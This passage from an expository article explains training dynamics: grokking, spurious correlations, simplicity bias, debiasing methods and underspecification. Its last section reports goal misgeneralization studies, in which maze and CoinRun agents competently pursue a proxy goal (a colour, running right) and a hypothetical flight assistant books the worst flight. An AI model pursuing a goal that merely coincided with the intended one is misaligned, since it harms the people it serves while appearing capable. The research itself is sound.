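steps with fresh data, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved this for a particular class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. A parity of k bits has a leap of k, so the conjecture gives d^(k−1), in agreement with the drift calculation for sparse parity.

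| Function to learn | Leap | Steps grow as | That power for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparing the rows. Adding one intermediate term, z₁z₂, makes the product of four bits far easier to learn. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, can't benefit from the intermediate terms and need on the order of d⁴ examples for all three functions.

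In a simulation with 100 bits, Abbe and colleagues used a function with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. The error fell in four separate drops with plateaus between them. The network learned the terms after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. If training had stopped at the second plateau, the model would have clearly improved twice but wouldn't have used any of the last nine relevant bits.

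### Repeated passes over a small dataset

Fresh data helps because chance matches between irrelevant features and the labels in one batch don't carry over to the next. If training instead cycles through the same n examples, an irrelevant feature that happens to match the labels pushes its weight in the same direction on every pass.

When the linear example is trained repeatedly on the same n examples, the average push on a typical irrelevant weight is about σ/√n instead of zero, and the largest of d such pushes is about σ√(2 ln d/n). With 500 examples and 1,000 irrelevant features, the largest push is 0.17σ, compared with 0.1σ for the relevant feature. More passes increase both weights in the same proportion, so the irrelevant weight stays larger. The relevant feature usually gets the largest weight only if the number of distinct examples is above 2(σ/μ)² ln d, or about 1,400, which is also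 the number of steps needed with fresh data.

This argument applies only early in training, when the pushes are roughly constant. As the model fits its training examples, its errors shrink and the pushes weaken. Slower processes can then change which features it uses.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, in which x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, counting only the remainder after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

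There are 9,312 such equations. A two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 400,000 parameters, trained on a random half of them. The rest formed a validation set, used to test the model on equations it hadn't trained on. The model answered almost all the training equations correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the validation equations, it showed very little sign of improvement until step 100,000, but it was close to perfect after about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking".

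Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize, meaning to do well on new cases. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose together. For another operation, the composition of rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50% when the training set contained 25–30% of the table. On some operations, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. On one of these, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it just memorized the training equations.

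Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But Power and colleagues had turned it off in the million-step run, so it wasn't essential.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Barak and colleagues saw it in sparse parity when they trained on a limited set of examples with suitable weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other simple models. They also induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions containing what they called spurious information.

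### Why generalization can come so late

Most recent explanations involve two processes that run at different speeds. One quickly fits the training examples using whatever distinguishes them, and the other slowly learns the features that apply to new cases. The explanations differ on why the slow process continues after the fast one has fitted the training examples.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses this in a model with one core feature and d irrelevant ones. The core feature always determines the label, but its values are only ±ε, with ε small, while the irrelevant features vary on a scale of 1. The core feature's weight is a product of two parameters, so it grows slowly at first. Training repeatedly uses the same n examples.

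The irrelevant weights soon settle on chance correlations in the examples. If d is less than n, these correlations can't fit the labels exactly. With 360 irrelevant features and 400 examples, about a tenth of the squared error remains, and it keeps increasing the core weight. As the core feature accounts for more of each label, the irrelevant weights shrink. This slow stage takes time proportional to 1/ε. It doesn't require weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the model from learning the core feature at all. In one experiment with ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 did this.

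If d is greater than n, the irrelevant features can fit every training label, which leaves almost no error to drive the core weight. Test accuracy then ends at 50%, no matter how long training continues. When d is only just below n, there is a further delay because the remaining irrelevant weights can spoil predictions even after the core weight has nearly reached its final value.

In other explanations, weight decay plays the main role. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that training loss was low whenever the overall size of the weights was large enough, but test loss was low only when that size was in an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data early and generalize only after weight decay has shrunk its weights into that range.

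This suggests that the delay should be inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay strength. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived such a law for linear models and found that it also held for modular addition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same relationship in a grid of 84 by 90 networks trained on modular addition. In that account, weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and the small remaining error drives it to learn better features.

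Weight decay helps only within a certain range. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of ten networks generalized late at a weight decay strength of 0.01 or below. All ten did at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average time fell from about 12,700 steps to 2,100 across that range. Only three did at a strength of 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) disputes that the size of the weights is what matters. It argues that generalization is better predicted by how many directions the network's internal representation uses, a measure that drops shortly before the network generalizes. It also cites earlier work that found weight decay necessary for grokking. Gning and Dohmatob's model and the million-step run by Power and colleagues both contradict that as a general rule.

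The best-supported explanation is therefore that models fit the examples faster than they learn the relevant features. Weight decay and leftover training error can each keep the slower process going. Most of the theory from 2026 comes from preprints about linear models or small arithmetic tasks, so the formulas for the length of the delay may not carry over to larger networks.

### When reusing data speeds up learning

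Repeating examples can also reduce the number of steps. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute the parity of six out of 20 bits, using the whole dataset for every step. With 16,384 examples, a network learned the rule in 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it needed more than 2,000 steps, and each step took 64 times as much computation.

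Chance correlations in the smaller dataset made the network's output layer grow faster, which made the gradients in its first layer larger, so the first layer learned the relevant bits sooner. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, even though random labels contain no information about the rule. Better starting weights, or separate learning rates for the two layers, could remove the advantage of the smaller dataset.

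Power and colleagues found that training on less data took more steps, but their training sets were barely large enough for the network to generalize, whereas the 16,384 examples in the parity experiment were far more than enough to identify the rule. Liu, Goel and colleagues don't expect repetition to reduce the number of steps in linear regression, and they doubt that the effect would be directly visible in most real collections of text.

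Reusing examples can also reduce how many distinct ones training needs. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) shows that even two gradient steps on each example can overcome limits that apply when every step uses a new one. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds a similar advantage in reusing the full dataset at every step when the label depends on a single hidden weighted sum. Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjectured that reuse lowers the number of examples from about d^(L−1) to d^(L/2) for functions with a leap L of at least 2. For a leap of 4, that would mean about d² examples instead of d³.

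### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when validation performance stops improving. It works well when a model learns the relevant features before the noise, as the spindly networks in the previous section do. Sparse parity and grokking are exceptions to this pattern.

In sparse parity, validation error stays near 50% for most of training, so a rule that stops training after a fixed number of steps without improvement may stop it far too soon. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues studied a closely related problem, in which the label is still a product of k inputs but the inputs are normally distributed numbers instead of bits. They proved that if the first layer of a narrow two-layer network stops training too early, by a factor that is a power of log d, no choice of output weights can fit the product, even with unlimited data for choosing them. The first-layer weights may have started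 to move in the right direction, but not far enough to be useful.

With grokking, the validation curve can be a misleading guide to when to stop training. In the division experiment, validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Standard early stopping would have kept a model from around step 100, which had learned almost nothing about division. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee better generalization, including a long enough period of training after the loss is already low.

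However, a long plateau may also never end, as with x³ + xy² + y or in Gning and Dohmatob's model with more irrelevant features than examples. The network's weights can help distinguish such a plateau from one that will end. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training, which doesn't require knowing the relevant bits. While the loss was still flat, this change was clearly larger than in a network that was only learning noise. Comparing a network on a plateau with one trained on random labels can therefore show whether it is making progress. If it isn't, or if the dataset is barely large enough, collecting more examples is likely to help more than further passes over the old ones.

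## Why a simpler misleading feature delays the right one

New examples soon rule out irrelevant features, but a spurious feature keeps matching most of the labels no matter how many examples arrive. In the lever task with the switch, suppose the lamp agrees with the switch on 95% of trials. A learner that compared whole rules with the data would still learn quickly, because a single disagreeing case rules out "follow the lamp", and there is a 99% chance that 90 trials include at least one. Neural networks usually take far longer because they tend to learn the easier feature first, and once they predict well from it, the gradient towards the other feature shrinks.

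### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules rather than complex ones. "Simple" can be defined in several ways. According to a short review in *Position* (2026), networks first learn differences between the average inputs of the classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Other studies found that networks learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. According to the same review, however, networks may just favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and in natural data those patterns may happen to be simple.

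Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly. For N examples, the total length is

length of the rule + N × (extra bits per example).

When the number of examples, N, is small, a simple rule gives the shortest total description, because the rule's own length makes up most of the total. As N grows, a longer but more accurate rule eventually gives a shorter total, because its accuracy shortens the description of the examples by more than the rule's extra length.

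Suppose the core rule is always right and the shortcut is right with probability q. Correcting the shortcut's errors then takes −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per example, which is 0.47 bits at q = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at q = 0.99. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it becomes shorter than the shortcut plus its corrections after about 2,100 examples at q = 0.9 and about 12,400 at q = 0.99.

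Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious feature, and report that networks switched between features in the predicted order. They also point out that simplicity bias can be useful. With enough data, the shortest description may include complicated cues about where each example came from, such as watermarks, and these can fail in a new setting. With less data, describing these cues would add more length than it saves, so the shortest description leaves them out.

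The strength of the bias also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon on digits with an added spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, then the more prominent feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at the same time.

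### How the spurious feature gets ahead

At the start of training, the agreeing cases, a fraction q of the total, push the spurious feature's weight up and the disagreeing cases push it down, so the net push is proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Every case pushes the core feature's weight up, so that weight would grow faster if both features were equally easy to learn. The spurious feature's weight grows faster only if that feature is easier to learn by enough to make up the difference.

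Two theoretical studies express this as a condition on the strengths of the features, meaning how large they are in the input. Write β_c for the strength of the core feature and β_s for that of the spurious one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linearized network and finds that the spurious feature grows faster at first if

β_s(2q − 1) > β_c.

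Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied a two-layer convolutional network and found a similar condition with cubes:

β_s³(2q − 1) > β_c³.

At q = 0.98, the second condition holds if the spurious feature is 1.4% stronger than the core one, but at q = 0.6 it has to be 71% stronger. In this network, each weight grows in proportion to the square of its current size, so a small early lead soon becomes large.

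Deng and colleagues also trained the network on artificial data with q = 0.98. When the spurious feature was stronger, the network reached 97.7% accuracy overall but 0% on the worst group of cases. When the core feature was stronger, the network learned it despite the same imbalance.

Qiu and colleagues derived the initial pushes for parities from the number of bits involved. The core parity gets the same push as it would without a spurious feature, while the spurious parity gets 2q − 1 times the normal push for a parity of its length. In the earlier example with 101 bits, the average push was about 0.04 for a two-bit parity and 0.0004 for a four-bit parity. If the two-bit parity is spurious and q = 0.9, its push is 0.032, or 80 times that of the four-bit core parity. Even at q = 0.51, its push is about twice as large, so a big difference in complexity can matter much more than the agreement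 rate.

### Experiments with Boolean features

Qiu and colleagues used their artificial dataset to measure how long a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. The core and spurious functions were either both parities or both staircases, with the staircases thresholded at zero to give yes-or-no labels. The spurious function usually involved fewer bits. In the main experiments, they trained a two-layer network with 100 units on fresh examples.

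The experiments tested which feature a network relied on by using balanced data, where the two functions are unrelated. The core score is 1 if the network's answers always match the core function, 0 if they match no more often than chance, and −1 if they are always the opposite. The spurious score is defined the same way. The experiments also retrained the last layer on balanced data to test whether the network had learned a feature internally without using it much in its answers.

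With a spurious parity of four bits, a core parity of ten and an agreement rate of q = 0.9, the network learned the spurious parity first and the core one only later. Simpler spurious functions generally caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core function slowed learning considerably. Raising q made little difference up to about 0.8, but beyond that the time needed to learn the core function rose sharply.

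When the network kept receiving fresh examples, it eventually learned the core function perfectly, even at q = 0.99. When Qiu and colleagues instead trained networks on a fixed dataset of 20,000 or 40,000 parity examples, high agreement rates clearly reduced the final core score. Many runs ended with a low score, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

Most of the network's units specialized in either the spurious feature or the core one. Some developed large weights on the spurious positions early in training and kept them. The core function emerged later, in units that had not developed these large weights. Units in a four-layer network split similarly, and core units in one layer relied mainly on core units in the layer below.

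The network usually kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. At q around 0.6, it gradually lost the spurious feature as it learned the core one, but at high agreement rates the spurious feature remained even after long training with weight decay. Qiu and colleagues also showed, under simplifying assumptions, that late in training the units devoted to the spurious feature receive, on average, no gradient towards the core positions. They suggest that a small network might therefore run out of units and never learn the core feature.

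### Why the core gradient shrinks

The slow-down follows from the negative-logarithm loss. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature. Since that feature is right with probability q, the network does best by giving its answer a probability of q. In log-odds, the scale on which such models add up evidence, this is

log(q/(1 − q)),

or about 2.2 at q = 0.9 and 4.6 at q = 0.99.

With this loss, each example pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true answer. The push is therefore proportional to 1 − q for an agreeing case, where p = q, and to q for a disagreeing case, where p = 1 − q.

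Agreeing cases push the spurious feature's weight up by q × (1 − q), and disagreeing cases push it down by (1 − q) × q. These amounts are equal, so the weight stops changing.

For the core feature, both kinds of case push in the same direction, so the total is 2q(1 − q). A network that has learned nothing gives every answer a probability of 1/2, which makes the push 1/2 on every case. The ratio of the two is

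2q(1 − q) ÷ 1/2 = 4q(1 − q).

Qiu and colleagues proved that the same factor applies when one part of a network has fully learned the spurious feature and the output of the rest is still close to zero. The gradient towards the core feature in the rest of the network is then 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the spurious correlation.

| Agreement rate q | Push from one agreeing case | Push from one disagreeing case | Core gradient, relative to q = 0.5 | Steps needed, relative to q = 0.5 |
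|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 250 |

The agreeing cases push the core weight only slightly because the network already predicts them well. Each disagreeing case still pushes it strongly, but there are few such cases. At q = 0.99, one disagreeing case pushes the core weight as much as 99 agreeing ones.

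The last column uses the drift formula from the previous section, in which the number of steps is proportional to (σ/μ)². The average push μ shrinks by the factor 4q(1 − q), and so does the variance σ², because most individual pushes are smaller too. The number of steps is therefore multiplied by 1/(4q(1 − q)). When q is close to 1, this is roughly 1/(4(1 − q)), so learning takes about ten times as many steps if disagreeing cases are ten times rarer.

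This may explain much of the apparent threshold near q = 0.8. In the formula, the delay grows by a factor of only 1.6 between q = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and then by a factor of about 16 between 0.8 and 0.99, without a sudden jump. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the spurious feature gets the larger initial push only when q is high enough, and a high q makes it harder for gradient descent to undo what the spurious units have learned.

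The factor describes the moment when the network has learned the spurious feature and almost none of the core one. The slow-down eases later. Suppose the network has become very confident in the core feature, and let s be the log-odds that the spurious feature adds when the two agree and subtracts when they disagree. The loss is then nearly proportional to

qe⁻ˢ + (1 − q)eˢ,

which is smallest at s = ½ log(q/(1 − q)). This is half the original value, and the core gradient is now multiplied by 2√(q(1 − q)), or 0.6 at q = 0.9 and 0.2 at q = 0.99.

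This calculation also helps explain why networks keep the spurious feature. Using it makes them more confident on the many agreeing cases, which lowers the loss by more than the few disagreeing cases raise it. Qiu and colleagues write that the spurious contribution would vanish if confidence in the core feature were unlimited, but minimizing their loss formula gives a contribution of half the original log-odds. Their experiments are consistent with the spurious contribution remaining substantial.

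### XOR with a linear shortcut

The derivation above assumes that the network has already learned the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a network from its random starting weights in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ (their parity, or XOR), and the third bit agrees with the label with probability q. The remaining bits are random. The paper uses λ for 1 − q, the share of cases where the third bit disagrees with the label, whereas Qiu and colleagues use λ for q.

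The third bit is an easy shortcut because it is informative on its own, unlike the first two. The network's two layers train together on fresh batches of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into two phases.

In the first phase, the network's weights are small and its predictions are still close to 50%. After a very brief period when some units' shortcut weights change sign, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut weights get an additional push that is roughly √d times larger, or 100 times larger with 10,000 bits. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut almost completely, although nothing has yet suppressed the growth of the XOR weights.

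The second phase takes up most of the training time. Let p be the typical probability that the network gives to the answer indicated by the shortcut. The shortcut weights then grow at a rate proportional to

q − p.

The shortcut stops growing when p reaches q, the same balance point as in the derivation of 4q(1 − q). If q is extremely close to 1, p doesn't reach it before training ends, so the shortcut keeps growing. The agreeing cases produce smaller and smaller gradients, and there are too few disagreeing cases to make up for this, so the XOR weights hardly grow.

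The main theorem covers tasks in which the number of bits d increases and disagreeing cases become rarer, with 1 − q shrinking faster than 1/log d. Without the shortcut, a number of steps of about log(d) divided by the learning rate would be enough to learn XOR. With the shortcut, accuracy after that many steps approaches 100% on agreeing cases and 0% on disagreeing ones. For moderately small starting weights, the theorem uses slightly fewer steps, by a factor of log log d. For much smaller starting weights, it covers the full number of steps but requires larger batches.

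This is consistent with the finding that a network eventually learned the core function at q = 0.99. The theorem concerns a limited number of steps and an agreement rate that approaches 1 as the inputs get longer, while Qiu and colleagues kept q fixed and let training continue. Because the theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, it doesn't provide a cut-off for a particular dataset.

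LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for what happens when q stays constant. In that case, p should eventually overshoot q. The growth rate q − p then becomes negative and the shortcut weights shrink, so the XOR weights can grow. In simulations with 100 bits, several units began to learn XOR around step 500 when disagreeing cases were common enough. As in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, separate units carried the two features, and the network didn't completely lose the shortcut.

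They also analysed an idealized network with a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

2q(1 − q) log(q/(1 − q)).

The factor with the logarithm is 0.40 at q = 0.9 and 0.09 at q = 0.99, so raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 makes learning about four times slower, compared with nine times slower under the factor 4q(1 − q). The slowdown is smaller because the single unit carries both features, and a stronger shortcut increases its output weight, which also speeds up XOR learning. But the simulated networks used separate units for the two features, so 4q(1 − q) may be the better guide. There is still no proof for full networks.

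### Waterbirds and last-layer retraining

Waterbirds, a dataset built by Sagawa and colleagues, is a standard test of the same competition in images. They put birds from photographs on land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background doesn't match the type of bird in 240 of the 4,795 training images, so q is 0.95. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

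Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on several versions of this dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% for the model trained with bird and background unrelated, but 73.8% for the model trained at q = 0.95. With the test backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the two models reached 94.7% and 93.7%. The second model could therefore recognize the birds almost as well as the first, but it gave too much weight to the background when it was visible.

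This suggests a remedy that requires little extra training. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features found by earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious feature for hair colour, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

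Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. These averages weight each combination of label and spurious feature by how common it is in the training data, where the spurious feature helps. A model that stops using that feature makes more mistakes when it agrees with the label but fewer when it disagrees.

Last-layer retraining works because networks keep the two features in largely separate units. On balanced data, q is 0.5 and log(q/(1 − q)) is zero, so the spurious feature doesn't help prediction. In their parity experiment, Qiu and colleagues found that the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious ones. After retraining on balanced data, these averages fell to 0.57 and 0.01. On Waterbirds, they found 135 units that mattered for recognizing the bird and 72 that mattered for the background, and only six were in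 both groups.

The remedy works only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. On Waterbirds, they may have learned it largely through pretraining on ImageNet, since Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random starting weights failed to learn the core feature at all. But pretraining isn't always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and a more difficult image below it determined the label. At q = 0.95 and q = 0.99, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the spurious image.

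Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the network from learning the spurious feature before the relevant one. Their method starts training on a small balanced subset, on which the average gradient towards the spurious feature is zero, and then gradually adds the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.3%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary training. The method relies on momentum. When they reset the momentum after the balanced stage, the network soon picked up the spurious feature.

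### Debiasing with early-stopped models

Last-layer retraining and gradual expansion both require someone to label the spurious feature in at least some of the data. Other methods try to find the disagreeing cases automatically. Just Train Twice, one of the best known, trains a first model briefly and assumes that the cases this model gets wrong are the disagreeing ones. It then trains a second model with extra weight on those cases. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%.

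The method depends on stopping the first round of training while the model follows the spurious feature and has learned little else. If training stops too early, the model's errors are nearly random, but if it stops too late, the model may already get many disagreeing cases right. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, the length of their first phase gives a minimum training time for the first model, at least in the XOR task.

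There may also be no suitable time to stop. In a set of 1,000 examples with q = 0.95, 50 are disagreeing cases. If the first model gets exactly those 50 wrong, giving each of them 19 times the normal weight balances the data. If it also gets 190 agreeing cases wrong, the same extra weight only lowers the effective agreement rate to about 82%. Increasing the weight further cannot lower the rate below 79%, because 190 of the 240 examples the model gets wrong are agreeing cases.

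Qiu and colleagues found this kind of failure when the spurious feature wasn't much simpler than the core one. They used staircases of 10 and 14 bits, with q = 0.9 and 60,000 examples. Both functions have easy early terms, so the network learned parts of each at the same time. They then measured the overlap between the cases the first model selected and the cases where the two features actually disagreed, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap stayed below 0.5 throughout training, and it was also below 0.5 on an image task in which the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious one was truck or car.

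The second round of training then made the results worse. On the staircase task, ordinary training had a core score of 0.56, while the debiasing methods scored between −0.31 and 0.28. On the image task, ordinary training scored 0.375 and the debiasing methods scored between −0.22 and 0.15. Last-layer retraining on balanced data did better than ordinary training on both tasks, scoring 0.62 and 0.55. Networks trained on balanced data from the start scored 0.76 and 0.70.

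Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide this weakness because their spurious features are much simpler than their core features. Published results may also be too optimistic because researchers usually tune the method on validation data in which the disagreeing cases are already labelled. They use this data to choose when to stop training the first model, how many cases to select and how much extra weight to give those cases.

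*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes training a network, finding the directions that dominate its weights, and training again while blocking changes in those directions, so that the network has to learn something else. This method doesn't rely on the first model's errors. Repeating it uncovered more varied features in a test with extreme simplicity bias. Deciding which of those features is the core one still takes some cases where the features disagree, or outside knowledge of the task.

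## What more training cannot fix when disagreeing cases are missing

When the agreement rate q is just below 1, a network can still learn the core feature, though slowly. When q = 1, the two features match in every training case, so they fit the data equally well. Which one the network learns then depends on its starting point and built-in biases, however long it trains.

### Two features that always agree

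The small model from the first section is a × switch + b × lamp. If the switch and the lamp agree on every trial, the loss always has the same slope in a as in b. Each gradient step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes.

Suppose a starts at −0.1 and b at 0.2. Both weights grow by the same amount during training, and the predictions on the training trials become almost perfect. But if the switch is set to "right" while the lamp is off, the sum is a − b, which is −0.3 at the start and still −0.3 after a million steps. The model gives the correct lever a probability of 43% throughout. With the two starting values swapped, it would be 57%. Programs usually draw starting weights from a random number generator, which is initialized with a number called the random seed. In this model, the seed alone determines which feature gets the larger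 weight. Weight decay would shrink the difference between the weights to zero, but the model would then give the correct lever a probability of only 50%.

The form of the input can also determine which feature the model relies on. Suppose the observation contains six copies of the lamp and all the weights start at zero. The seven weights then grow together to some value x. When the switch is set to "right", the sum is 7x if the lamp is on and −5x if it is off. By the time the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% in training, that probability is only 3.6% in a disagreeing case. If training continues until the first figure is 99.9%, the second falls to 0.7%, because the extra steps only make the model more confident in following the lamp.

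The same problem occurs without gradient steps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights by searching for weights on cost, stops and night travel that reproduce a customer's past choices. In both recorded choices, the customer took the only non-stop flight. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes all three things. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices just as well, but would mean she likes expensive night flights. An assistant that finds the second set books the worst available flight the next time. Searching longer wouldn't help, since both sets already fit perfectly. A recorded choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would rule out the wrong set.

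Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers in new cases. According to Shah and colleagues, the rule a network learns depends on random effects and on its inductive biases, the built-in preferences of the model and the training algorithm.

### Colour against shape in maze agents

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. The target's colour and shape always went together during training. They then separated the two by putting a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

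Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated where this preference came from. They noticed that when the game shrank its images for the agent, lines disappeared about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. To remove this difference, they drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. A training run now took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

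In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and was then tested on the same 1,000 mazes. Trained agents usually reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object crossed an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

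Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference, even though they navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If colour simply mattered more than shape, replacing red with green shouldn't have changed their preferences so much.

The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line through either, and nothing in the training mazes favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line and goes for the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it then goes for the line.

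They tested this explanation with 100 new agents and plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour grid. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

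Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who retrains the agent 100 times would have only an 18% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 512 training runs.

### Two million levels with the coin in the same place

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

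Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. The researchers ran the experiment five times and tested all the agents on levels they hadn't seen. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on the levels they had trained on. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agents with unlimited levels did best. Since all the agents trained for the same number of steps, these differences came from the number of distinct levels.

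With the number of training levels fixed at 500, an L2 penalty and randomly altered images also improved results on new levels, and adding randomness to the agent's actions improved them more. In a harder game with coins scattered across platforms, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the levels they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more levels of suitable difficulty to learn from.

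These results concern the skill of getting through a level. In standard CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every training and test level, so an agent that ignored the coin and ran right would earn the same score as one that pursued it. Two million levels therefore included no disagreeing cases.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

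Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was correct throughout, since it came only from coins. Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires the agent to be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation.

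An agent that runs to the right picks up some coins by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random-coin levels. A simple program that always moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

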